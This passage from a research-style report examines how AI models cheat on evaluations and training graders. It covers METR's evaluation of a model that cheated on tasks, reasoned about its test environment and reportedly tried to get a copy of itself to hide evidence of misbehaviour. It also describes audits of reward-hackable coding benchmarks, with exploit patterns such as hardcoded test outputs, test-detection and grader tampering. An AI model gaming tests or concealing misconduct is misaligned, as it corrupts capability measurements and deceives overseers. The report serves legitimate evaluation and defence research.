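| 0.2 | 972 hours |

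All four curves fit the four-hour tasks equally well. Twenty-hour tasks would help distinguish the curves, because the model would pass about 38% of those tasks under the steepest curve and 68% under the flattest. If the model cheated on those tasks, dropping the attempts removes evidence that could have shown which curve is right.

METR calculates its intervals with the bootstrap, fitting a new curve to each resampled set of results. With so few long tasks left, some of these curves are almost flat and reach 50% only at enormous task lengths. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), is best read as a sign that the data didn't establish an upper limit, not as evidence that the model could handle tasks that long.

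### When to report a lower bound

A month earlier, in May, METR had for a different reason reached the limit of what its tasks could measure, and it reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Lee explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it cannot, so that it can place the model between them. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks, METR can tell that the model is good but cannot determine how good it is.

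A lower bound is appropriate when the evidence is sound up to some limit and the only open question is how far above that limit the true value lies. This was true of Mythos Preview, because METR had run short of long tasks. Sol's passes were in doubt, so METR could not simply report its estimates of 71 and 270 hours as lower bounds.

METR could have defended a much lower minimum of about 5 hours, the bottom of the interval under the strictest rule. That minimum would still depend on METR having caught nearly all the cheating. OpenAI had given METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, which should have made cheating easier to find. But METR observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI's incident reports described the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

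Even a correct lower bound can mislead readers. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* criticises people who concluded from the Mythos Preview result that AI had "broken" the chart, and points out that the tasks had run out only at the 50% success rate, with plenty of room left at 80%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, well within METR's range. An evaluator who reaches the ceiling at one success rate can therefore also report the horizon at a higher one. This would not have fixed the Sol evaluation, because cheating affects the estimates at every success rate.

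The lasting solution is to add longer tasks, although a model can still cheat on them. METR's January expansion raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

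### What METR concluded without a reliable estimate

Although METR had no reliable time horizon estimate for Sol, it concluded that the model was "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art" on software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe Sol could fully automate AI research or had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

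OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing, supplied the scores, and METR did not name the benchmarks, so readers cannot check them. If Sol had also cheated on those benchmarks, its scores would have been too high, and accurate, lower scores would have supported METR's conclusion even more strongly. It would be more worrying if the scores were too low, for example because OpenAI had used a poor harness or had not given the model enough time.

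OpenAI later reported on Sol's launch page that the model came within one point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure that includes coding and scientific reasoning. This also supports the claim that Sol was close to its best competitors, although the index does not directly test whether a model can automate AI research.

The trend makes a very large jump unlikely. According to Newsroom America, METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. Going from 16 hours to 270 takes about four doublings, or 16 months at that rate, and METR published its Sol results only seven weeks after it added Mythos Preview to the chart. The comparison is rough because the true horizon of Mythos Preview may be well above 16 hours. More importantly, one reason to test a model before release is to find out whether it breaks the trend, and an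 evaluator who assumes the trend holds has left that untested.

Naam objects to the trend for a different reason, arguing that time horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do in real research work. Using data from the companies, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He estimates that projections from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If he is right, the trend is a poor guide to real work, but METR's conclusion that Sol could not automate AI research is more likely to be correct.

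That conclusion also assumes that the best existing models could not fully automate AI research either, which was reasonable in June 2026. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Results like this are more direct evidence about research ability than a comparison with other models.

Together, the scores and the trend justify saying that METR had seen no sign of a large jump in capability, but they are too weak to rule one out. METR mostly makes this clear by stating what it "believes" and giving its reasons, but a reader who saw only the conclusion could easily mistake it for a test result.

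### The statement on independence

METR opens its report with a note on its independence. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. According to a footnote, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve conclusions about safety. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of the review, and is free to publish anything that depends only on public information.

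But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". The right creates a selection problem even if OpenAI never used it, because readers of a reassuring report cannot know whether OpenAI would have allowed an alarming one. METR's assurance that it changed nothing applies only to this report.

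METR had used nearly the same words in its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for which it had a usable estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, so the note was not a response to the trouble with Sol. The Indian Express reports that METR gets most of its funding from private philanthropies and receives free computing credits, but no money, from the major AI companies.

A later METR study of Anthropic had different terms. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's statement. Anthropic could remove non-public information, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most convincing on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Readers could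 be more confident that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, but they had less evidence to check them against.

A useful statement on independence therefore covers who paid, whether the company could block a conclusion, whether it could remove evidence, and whether the evaluator may reveal that it did. In its note on Sol, METR is unusually frank about whether the company could block a conclusion, even though the answer makes METR's report less authoritative.

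### Did readers choose their own number?

One objection to METR's approach is that readers want a number and will pick one themselves if the evaluator doesn't. METR knows its data better than any journalist does, so leaving the choice to journalists may be irresponsible.

The press coverage partly supports this. The Decoder calls the figures "barely usable", but one of its subheadings says "Mythos still leads". That is true only if Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, since 71 or 270 hours would give no basis for putting Mythos Preview first. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also uses the 11.3-hour figure, despite its headline, to rank Sol alongside Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos.

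Neither ranking would be reliable even if the standard rule were correct. Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours includes 16 hours, the lower bound for Mythos Preview, so Sol could be above that bound. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) says that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the previous best or 10% above it.

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) and R&D World both give all three figures without choosing one. eWeek adds that the evaluation does not show that Sol can reliably do 270 hours of human work, and R&D World includes METR's statement that none of the figures is robust. Four articles are too few to show how most readers reacted, but none of these four presented 270 hours as Sol's ability, and all of them reported that the result depended on how METR counted cheating.

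Publishing a single official number would probably have been worse than publishing three. If METR had published only 11.3 hours, journalists would have ranked Sol the same way, and their readers would have had no warning that the ranking depended on a scoring rule. Publishing all three figures also lets other researchers see how much the rule changes the estimate.

The objection identifies a real weakness, because METR gave readers three numbers, none of which they should use. A short statement of what the data support would have helped: "We could not measure Sol's time horizon reliably because it cheated too often. If we caught nearly all the cheating, its horizon is at least about 5 hours, but we cannot give an upper limit."

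## How often a training reward accepts wrong work

METR's reviewers could look for cheating in Sol's attempts before METR published a score, but training involves far too many attempts for that. A coding model usually earns its reward when its patch (its change to a program) passes the task's tests, and some tests accept wrong patches. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often this happens. Rajan first published the audit in June 2026 and had lowered or withdrawn its main claims by November.

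### From a passing patch to a confirmed exploit

Rajan audited 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker. For each task, the attacker received the bug report (the "issue"), the tests that a patch has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, with a label saying that the exploit must not be this fix. It could then propose up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Of its 127 patches, 25 passed, across 14 tasks.

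A patch can pass because the attacker wrote the correct fix rather than an exploit, so Rajan compared every passing patch with the reference solution. He first compared the text, ignoring spacing and comments. For patches that differed, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote a short program that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs and marked which ones the issue describes. Rajan ran this program twice on the reference solution, discarded any input that gave inconsistent results, and then ran it on the patch. If any result differed from the reference, Rajan counted the patch as an exploit and the task as hackable.

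On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were the reference solution or trivial rewordings of it. Each of the other 11 had at least one patch that behaved differently. The rate is therefore 28.6% (14 of 49) without the comparison and 22.4% (11 of 49) with it.

Some exploits were blatant, returning the exact value the test expected or behaving correctly only when they detected that a test was running. Others looked more like incomplete fixes, such as one that handled the version number in the issue but still crashed on other formats. A person also read all of this attacker's passing patches, and counting only those the person labelled as hacks lowers the rate to 16.3% (8 of 49).

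### How the rate depends on the attacker

Rajan repeated the audit on the same tasks and tests with a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, running it three times with the excerpt from the reference solution and three times without.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that differs from the reference on any input | On an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
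| Sonnet 5.5 without the excerpt (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The stronger attacker more than doubled the rate. It also found different exploits in different runs, and it hacked 35 of the 49 tasks (71%) at least once over the three runs with the excerpt. Rajan concludes that a hackability rate depends on both the tests and the attacker, and that auditors should name the attacker and repeat the run.

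The 32.0% may be more relevant to training, because a model in training does not see the reference solution. But without the excerpt, the attacker often wrote the correct fix by accident. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 matched the reference solution, so counting every passing patch as an exploit would have been wrong for nearly a third of them. With the excerpt, 6 of 141 matched. Fixing a small bug is often the shortest way to pass its tests, and the attacker may also have memorised some solutions from this public benchmark.

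All these rates come from a small sample. The Wilson interval for 11 of 49 is about 13% to 36%. For one run of the stronger attacker, which scored 28 of 49, it is about 43% to 70%. Rajan reports that the stronger attacker averaged 57.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. That standard deviation measures only how much the attacker's results varied between runs on the same 49 tasks, but it is easy to mistake for a much narrower interval.

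Even the wider intervals require a random sample of tasks, but Rajan took the first 50 in the dataset and dropped one because its reference solution failed in the audit's set-up. The remaining 49 all come from 2 of the benchmark's 12 code repositories, the astronomy library Astropy and the web framework Django. The range of 13% to 36% therefore applies at best to tasks like these, and Rajan has no basis for extending it to all 500 in the benchmark.

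Researchers also use SWE-bench Verified mainly to test finished models. On R2E-Gym, a set of tasks built for training, Rajan found that between 2 and 4 of 16 usable tasks were hackable. The count is uncertain because Rajan had saved only excerpts of the exploits and could not run them again. An exact count would not make the estimated rate much more precise, because there are only 16 tasks. The Wilson intervals for 2 and 4 hackable tasks together range from about 3% to 49%.

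Newer benchmarks did better against a single quick attack. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE 1.1, a set of coding tasks written from scratch, and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks. However, it hacked 23 of 100 in a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. These figures are not comparable with the 57.8%, because the attacker generally had one attempt per task in each setting and Rajan counted a patch as a hack only if it failed an additional check that the reference solution passed.

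### Wrong fixes in real training data

An attacker's success rate measures how often exploits can pass the tests, but a model in training may never look for those exploits. Rajan therefore also examined patches that developers had already used for training. SWE-smith is a public collection of coding tasks, and its developers released 5,016 recorded attempts that they had used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests, so the tests determined which attempts the model learned from, much as a reward does.

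Rajan took one patch per task from 12 code repositories, leaving out those identical to the reference solution, and obtained a usable comparison for 873. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the issue describes. Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 169 under fixed written rules, and could clear patches but not add new ones. It judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873, 95% interval 5.4% to 8.7%), 91 to be harmless and 18 to be unclear. One wrong fix removed two security checks from a login component, and another detected the test's random data and returned stored answers.

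A report on this audit needs both 19.4% and 6.9%. The 19.4% comes from running code, so anybody with the patches and the inputs can check it. But it includes differences that do not matter, such as results in a different order, and in 15 of the harmless cases the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did. Reporting only this figure would suggest that about a fifth of the patches were wrong. The 6.9% is closer to what readers want to know, but it depends on a model's judgement and leaves out the 109 differences that the model dismissed or could not decide.

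The verdicts also depend on which model reviews the cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same 169 cases without seeing the Opus verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 fixes that Opus had judged wrong, and judged another 32 wrong. Counting only the fixes that both models judged wrong gives a rate of 6.4%, while counting those that either judged wrong gives 10.5%. The higher rate lies outside the 95% interval because that interval treats the Opus verdicts as correct, just as METR's intervals each assumed that one way of counting cheating was right. No person labelled any of the cases. Both reviewers and the model that wrote the inputs belong to the Claude family, so an error they share would not show up as disagreement.

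The true share of wrong patches could be higher than 19.4%, because a handful of inputs can miss a fault and nobody reviewed the 361 patches that differed only on cases the issue does not mention. But the 873 patches exclude those identical to the reference, which made up 7% of all the patches Rajan extracted. If the proportion is similar in these 12 repositories, including the identical patches would lower the 6.9% to about 6.4%.

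Rajan ran the same procedure on 485 patches from the data used to train a model on R2E-Gym. Of these, 16.7% differed from the reference on a case in the issue, and the first review judged 5.4% to be wrong fixes. These results are similar to the SWE-smith figures, which makes it less likely that those figures are specific to one dataset, although models from the same family again made the judgements.

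### Why leaderboard scores do not validate the audit

If the tests on hackable tasks are too loose, models should pass those tasks more often. Rajan checked this in the public results of 134 systems on SWE-bench, comparing only tasks that human raters had judged similarly difficult. The systems' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run than on the rest, and 130 of the 134 systems passed the hacked tasks more often.

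All 130 systems attempted the same 49 tasks, so their results don't confirm the gap independently. If the 28 tasks happened to be easy, almost every system would show the gap. Rajan therefore drew 2,000 random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty ratings and calculated the gap for each. At most one set reached 28.6 points, which seems to confirm the audit.

But the attacker can only hack a task if it can pass the tests at all. Some tasks are too hard for both the attacker and ordinary models, perhaps because passing the tests takes a lot of code. Those tasks all count as "not hackable" and lower that group's pass rate, even if no system ever cheats. The attacker passed 32 tasks, honestly or not, including all 28 hackable ones. The gap for all 32 is 27.1 points, nearly the same as for the 28. When Rajan also matched the random sets on whether the attacker could pass each task, 9%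 of the sets had a gap of at least 28.6 points.

That 9% does not rule out an effect of loose tests on scores, because only four of the 32 passable tasks were not hackable, which leaves very little to compare. Combining the three attacker runs gives a clearer result. For the 29 tasks hacked in at least two runs, the gap is 30.9 points, and matched random sets reach it only 1.4% of the time. Rajan calls the effect real but modest. Even that may slightly overstate it, because Rajan compared six lists of hackable tasks with passable ones this way, and the only two results below 5% came from lists that largely overlap.

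The clearest reason the leaderboard check cannot validate the audit is that a less accurate list of tasks did better on it. The original list of 14 tasks, including the three false alarms, had a gap of 14.1 points. When Rajan removed the false alarms, the gap fell to 7.6 points, probably because a task on which the attacker accidentally produces the correct fix is also easy for other models.

### TestJack's much higher estimate

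In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 4,487 runs in which leading models had passed tasks from five coding benchmarks, and concluded that 1,545 of them (34.4%) violated the task's requirements. The runs were ordinary attempts to solve the tasks, not attacks.

In their method, an agent based on GPT-5.5 reads the task's instructions and the patch, and writes a test for each requirement the patch seems to violate. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent checks that the instructions call for the tested behaviour. If the instructions only imply a requirement and more than half of the models missed it, the method attributes the failure to the instructions and still accepts the patch.

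The 34.4% average depends heavily on which benchmarks the researchers included, so it should not be read as the usual error rate of coding benchmarks. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, though the SWE-Marathon sample was 28 passing runs on only two tasks. DeepSWE supplied 63% of the runs and 80% of the refuted ones. Without it, the overall rate would be 18.6%.

The 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified is compatible with Rajan's 57.8% on tasks from the same benchmark because the two figures measure different things. Rajan's is the share of tasks on which a determined attacker could cheat, while the 7.6% is a share of the passes by a model that was trying to do the work.

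On DeepSWE, the two audits seem to disagree. Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5% of passing runs. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound and points out that the two audits used different models, runs and rules for confirming an error. Rajan also used a later version of the benchmark and skipped tasks that already had a fix.

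An intermediate result in Rajan's audit suggests that the rule for confirming an error explains much of the gap. Of the 1,344 patches, 542 (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions, which is close to the other audit's 43.5%. Two models then screened the 542 independently and agreed that 47 were wrong, and a stricter review by a model confirmed 12 of these. So the two audits found discrepancies at similar rates but counted very different numbers of them as errors. Neither final figure is obviously right, because the other audit accepts a discrepancy after a single model has reviewed the test, while Rajan's discards every case on which its reviewers disagree or are unsure.

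TestJack's results also depend on the procedure. On three of the benchmarks, the full method refuted 43% of passing runs. A shortcut that reuses tests written for one patch on other patches for the same task refuted 64%, but the full method refuted only about half of those same runs. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague instructions. They calculate that removing the refuted runs lowers the models' overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%, but this correction doesn't restore correct work that the original tests wrongly rejected.

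The study therefore supports the claim that automatically written tests contradict about a third of these passes. The stronger claim, that about a third of the passes are wrong, depends on how well the models judged what the instructions require.

### Do loose tests harm training?

A reward can accept wrong work without making the trained model noticeably worse. Rajan makes no claim about this but cites Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which tested it in a preregistered experiment. Zhang used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. MBPP+, a later project, added about 105 more tests per exercise.

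Zhang trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 of the exercises. The reward came from the original tests in one condition and from the extra tests in the other. The conditions were otherwise identical, and Zhang ran each with five seeds. Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the trained models on 292 held-out tasks.

The models trained with the stricter reward finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Before the experiment, Zhang had decided that a loss of 1.5 points or more would matter. The upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, so Zhang could rule out an average effect large enough to matter, which Hong and colleagues could not do in their biology trial. A smaller loss remains possible. The bound also held for two other small models, although for one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, it held on all the held-out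 tasks together but not on the MBPP tasks alone.

The loose tests inflated the training reward. Models trained with them collected 8.37 points more reward during training, with no matching gain on the held-out tasks. A team that judged its progress by the training reward would have mistaken the extra reward for better performance.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the first model that had failed the extra tests. Under rules that a human reviewer had approved, 48% were wrong. The figure had been 69% under the first set of rules and fell twice as the reviewer found more reasons not to blame the program, such as an extra test that rejected correct code. In Rajan's training data, 60 of the 169 differences (36%) were wrong fixes. In both studies, fewer than half of the apparent errors were real, so an author who reports every disagreement as an error is likely to overstate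 the problem badly.

The effect may be small because the models were not learning to cheat. Loose tests seem to have rewarded mistakes that the models were already making. Samples from the untrained models contained the same kinds of wrong answers, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang doubled the length of training for the two other small models and again found no growth, although for Llama the test was too weak to rule out a moderate rise.

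Larger models may behave differently. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and to short exercises, while SWE-agent-LM-32B is more than twenty times as large and works on whole code repositories. But Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments in which training stalled or collapsed when researchers deliberately made a grader accept certain wrong answers every time. Rajan cites a project that tightened the tests in three coding datasets and reported better training results. The MBPP experiment is good evidence against a large average loss in one setting, but it does not justify leaving loose tests in place for a much more capable model.

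### What changed between June and November

In June, Rajan claimed that 28.6% of the audited tasks were hackable, that models passed those tasks 14.1 points more often, and that an automated process had repaired 9 of 11 tasks. When Rajan checked these claims by running code, the rate fell to 22.4%, the 14.1-point gap was hard to distinguish from chance, and few of the repairs held up.

The June version presented its rate of 28.5% as a minimum, since a better attacker might find more exploits. But it applied this minimum to all of SWE-bench Verified, although the audit covered only 49 of the 500 tasks. The audit had also counted correct fixes as exploits on three tasks, so the evidence available in June did not establish the minimum even for the 49 audited tasks. Sonnet 5.5 did later hack well over 28.5% of those 49.

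The November version lists each original claim next to its correction and explains the error. The old figures still appear in Zhang's July paper, which says that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks Rajan audited accept a wrong solution. The upper figure includes the three false alarms. The lower one comes from the R2E-Gym sample, where Rajan originally reported 4 hackable tasks out of 16 and now reports 2 to 4.

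The training data supports a firmer statement about the rewards than the attack rates do, because its patches had already passed the tests and been used to train a model. The strongest defensible claim is: "In samples from two public training sets for coding models, 17% to 19% of the patches that passed the tests but differed in text from the reference solution also behaved differently from it on a case described in the issue. AI reviewers judged roughly 5% to 11% to be wrong fixes. No person has checked those judgements, and nobody has measured how much these patches harmed the models trained on them."

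## Claims that a grader has been fixed

When an audit finds exploits, developers usually repair the grader and describe it as "patched", "hardened" or "robust". Readers may take any of these words to mean that cheating no longer works. The developers may have shown only, for example, that one known exploit now fails or that one attacker succeeds less often than before. Several research groups have attacked repaired graders and found that many of the repairs were partial.

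### When the same attacker stops succeeding

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent reads a benchmark's code, lists its flaws and builds an exploit. BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch the benchmarks, and almost all of the original exploits stopped working. A team that stopped there could truthfully say that it had patched the exploits it knew about. But when they ran BenchJack again, it often found new exploits, and only four of the patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. They blame the weaker results on the design of the other benchmarks. For example, if the agent and the grader run in the same process,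 a patch blocks one way of tampering but leaves others open.

The researchers then alternated attacks and patches for three rounds on four benchmarks that had better designs. The share of hackable tasks fell below 10% on all four. It reached 0% on WebArena, which tests web browsing, and OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use. Wang and colleagues call these two "fully patched and unhackable".

The evidence supports the narrower claim that BenchJack no longer found an exploit after at most three rounds of patching. This is useful evidence because BenchJack could read the graders' code and had already broken both benchmarks. However, the patches targeted exploits that BenchJack itself had found, so its later failure resembles a high score on tasks that a model has trained on. A different attacker might look for other flaws. BenchJack and the patching agent also both ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's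 coding agent, so they may have missed the same flaws.

Stopping as soon as the attacker fails is also risky, because the attacker may have failed by chance. Rajan's attacker found different exploits in different runs. If a grader still has a flaw that the attacker finds in half of its runs, a loop that stops after one failed run has an even chance of leaving the flaw in place. WebArena's 812 tasks reduce this risk less than one might expect, because most of the flaws that BenchJack reported affected either a single task or an entire benchmark. One missed flaw in shared grading code could therefore take the rate from 0% back to nearly 100%.

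Even an attacker's repeated failure does not show that a grader is accurate. Rajan had an agent attack Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, and the agent failed on all 61 tasks it finished. By the method used earlier for the fictional team, the 95% upper bound on the share of such tasks this attacker could exploit is about 5%. Rajan then took the correct outputs for 40 tasks, corrupted them in known ways, such as adding noise or deleting values, and ran them through the graders. Five of the 40 graders (12.5%) accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. The agent had finished four of those five tasks and scored zero on all four. It had been looking for shortcuts, while the corrupted outputs exposed graders that were too tolerant or did not check parts of the output.

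### A loop of attack, repair and validation

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng and colleagues used a relatively weak OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to repair graders for Terminal-Bench. They then tested the repaired graders by attacking them with three stronger models that had played no part in the repairs.

The procedure starts by moving the grader into its own environment and copying only certain output files to it. The agent can then no longer tamper with the grading program directly, but it can still submit misleading files. After this separation, the loop repeats three steps:

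1. **Attack.** The weak model reads the grader's code and gets up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. A judge model checks whether a rewarded attempt was really cheating.
2. **Repair.** A model studies the exploit and changes the grader, the agent's environment or the list of files to copy.
3. **Validation.** A reviewing model rejects repairs that weaken the checks or change the task. The new grader must also accept a stored collection of honest solutions, and a model that has seen neither the grader nor the reference solution must be able to solve the task.

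If a repair fails validation, the repairing model receives the reasons and tries again. If it passes, the next attack targets the repaired version. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds.

Validation is necessary because a grader that rejects everything can't be cheated. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three checks, attacks became slightly less successful, but the success rate of honest attempts fell to 71.2%. Testing on the stored solutions alone was not enough either. In one case, a repaired grader accepted all 11 of them but rejected a new honest solution that the model wrote from scratch. The rejection revealed that the repair had omitted from the list a file that the solution needed.

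The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, one of the stronger models, as a share of attempts. The model made three attempts at each of 102 tasks in each condition.

| What Opus 5 was asked to do | Original grader | After separation | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat, with no hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheat, with a list of publicly known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
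| Cheat, with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solve the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The fall from 69.9% to 12.1% is a large improvement, but an attacker that could read the grader still succeeded in 63.1% of its attempts, and at least once on 73 of the 102 tasks. The 63.1% figure is more relevant to a benchmark whose grading code is public, while 12.1% may be closer for a private test. Neither figure fits training well, since a model in training usually cannot read the grader but may make thousands of attempts and receive a reward after each one.

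The list of known exploits helped Opus 5 against the original graders but seems to have hindered it against the repaired ones, where it did better with no hints. A team that retested its repaired grader using only published exploits would have measured a 5.2% success rate and missed more than half of the successes that the same model achieved by looking for its own exploits.

The gap was even wider on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics chips. After the repairs, Opus 5 succeeded at cheating in 81.1% of attempts when it had the grader's code and in none when it didn't, with or without the list. Someone who reported only the attempts without the code could have claimed that the repairs had eliminated cheating.

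On Terminal-Bench, the new grader lowered the honest success rate only slightly, from 93.1% to 91.2%, which is equivalent to six fewer successes in 306 attempts. Some of those six may have been cheating that the new grader caught, because Zeng and colleagues counted every rewarded attempt in this condition as a success without checking how the model had obtained the reward. The drop was larger for some other combinations of model and benchmark. On SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, the honest success rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

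Zeng and colleagues did not choose the 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench at random. They chose tasks that Luna could still pass after the separation when given the reference solution, and for which they had validated honest solutions. This was sensible, because the validation step needs such solutions, but the results may not apply to tasks that no model has yet solved honestly. On those tasks, developers have little to check a repair against, and a model may be more likely to cheat.

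### Three failed attempts on one task

The label "robust" sounds much stronger than the evidence behind it. The loop can stop and give a task this label when all three attacks in a round fail, provided it has already accepted at least one repair and no earlier attack on the current version earned the reward.

The bound calculated for the fictional team's 24 tasks also works for repeated attempts at one task, if the attempts are independent. After three failures in three attempts, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, so the attacker might still succeed in nearly two-thirds of its attempts. The bound falls below 10% only after 29 failures in a row.

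The same problem affects one of the study's main results. Before the repairs, Opus 5 could hack 295 tasks across three benchmarks without hints. After the repairs, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them (68.1%). But if Opus 5 can still hack a task in a fifth of its attempts, it has about a 51% chance of failing all three, so the 201 probably include tasks that it can still hack. The success rate per attempt avoids this problem because it is calculated from hundreds of attempts and isn't used to judge whether any single task is fixed.

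Developers can learn more from each attempt by giving their attacker more help. When Zeng and colleagues hid the grader's code from the weak model during the loop, Opus 5, with access to the code, exploited the final graders in 91.2% of attempts, compared with 63.1% after the normal loop. A weak attacker that can see the grader's code can therefore find flaws that a stronger one could exploit, although here it still missed many.

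### Repairs that only a model had checked

Rajan's audit shows that a repaired grader can reject correct solutions when models both write the repairs and decide whether they work. A model wrote new tests to block the exploits found on SWE-bench Verified. Rajan ran these tests on the reference solutions and got a clear result for 105 of the tests. Of these, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference solution, though they may well have blocked the exploit. The causes included ordinary programming errors and, in one case, a test that required the opposite of a function's documented behaviour.

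In the first version of the procedure, nothing filtered out these faulty tests before a model judged whether they blocked the exploits. The model judged 7 of 8 hackable tasks to be repaired. When Rajan ran the tests, he could confirm only 1 of the 7, so a report based on the model's verdicts would have claimed 7 repairs with evidence for 1. The sample is tiny, and the Wilson interval for 1 of 7 is about 3% to 51%. Some of the tests would not run at all, so "confirmed one" is safer wording than "repaired one".

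The individual verdicts give a larger sample. Across four versions of the procedure, the judge labeled a test as blocking an exploit 92 times, and Rajan could check 61 of these verdicts by running code. Of those, 31 were correct. In 14 cases the test rejected the reference solution, and in the other 16 it accepted both the reference solution and the exploit.

Rajan now counts a wrong patch as fixed only if he has run a test that the reference solution passes and the wrong patch fails. He has such tests for 290 of the 324 wrong patches he has since identified in the SWE-smith training data. This is much better evidence than a model's opinion, but each test is checked against only one wrong patch and one correct patch. A different wrong patch might still pass, and the test might reject a correct solution that differs from the reference. Zeng and colleagues' loop guards against the first problem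 with repeated attacks and against the second by having a model solve each task from scratch.

### Repaired benchmarks under a new attack

A team can check its repairs more carefully, but "repaired" may still not mean what a reader expects. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised a benchmark of difficult programming tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, after OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the original tasks were broken. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. When the engineers rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone, and the team kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

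This is the repaired version in which Rajan found 23 of 100 sampled tasks hackable. One exploit implemented a security option that rejected only the two inputs used in the tests. Treating the 100 tasks as a simple random sample gives a Wilson interval of about 16% to 32%. On another 35 tasks, the attacker's patch passed but Rajan could not confirm whether it was correct, so the true rate could be considerably higher.

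The two findings are compatible because most of the repairs dealt with a different problem. Of the 391 repaired tasks, 357 had defects that made correct solutions fail, such as a requirement missing from the instructions or a faulty grading set-up. Only 34 of the 480 repaired or discarded tasks were classified as having insufficient tests. The engineers had decided not to write new tests, so they discarded 33 of these and added a single check to the other.

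The review was also better suited to finding tests that were too strict than too lenient. In one audit, a model examined only failed runs to judge whether the task was at fault, which can't reveal a test that accepts wrong work. In another, a model compared the instructions with the tests and the reference solution without running any code. An earlier automated audit did cover reward hacking. At the end, the team confirmed that every reference solution passed and every empty patch failed, but a grader that meets both conditions can still accept a patch that is half right.

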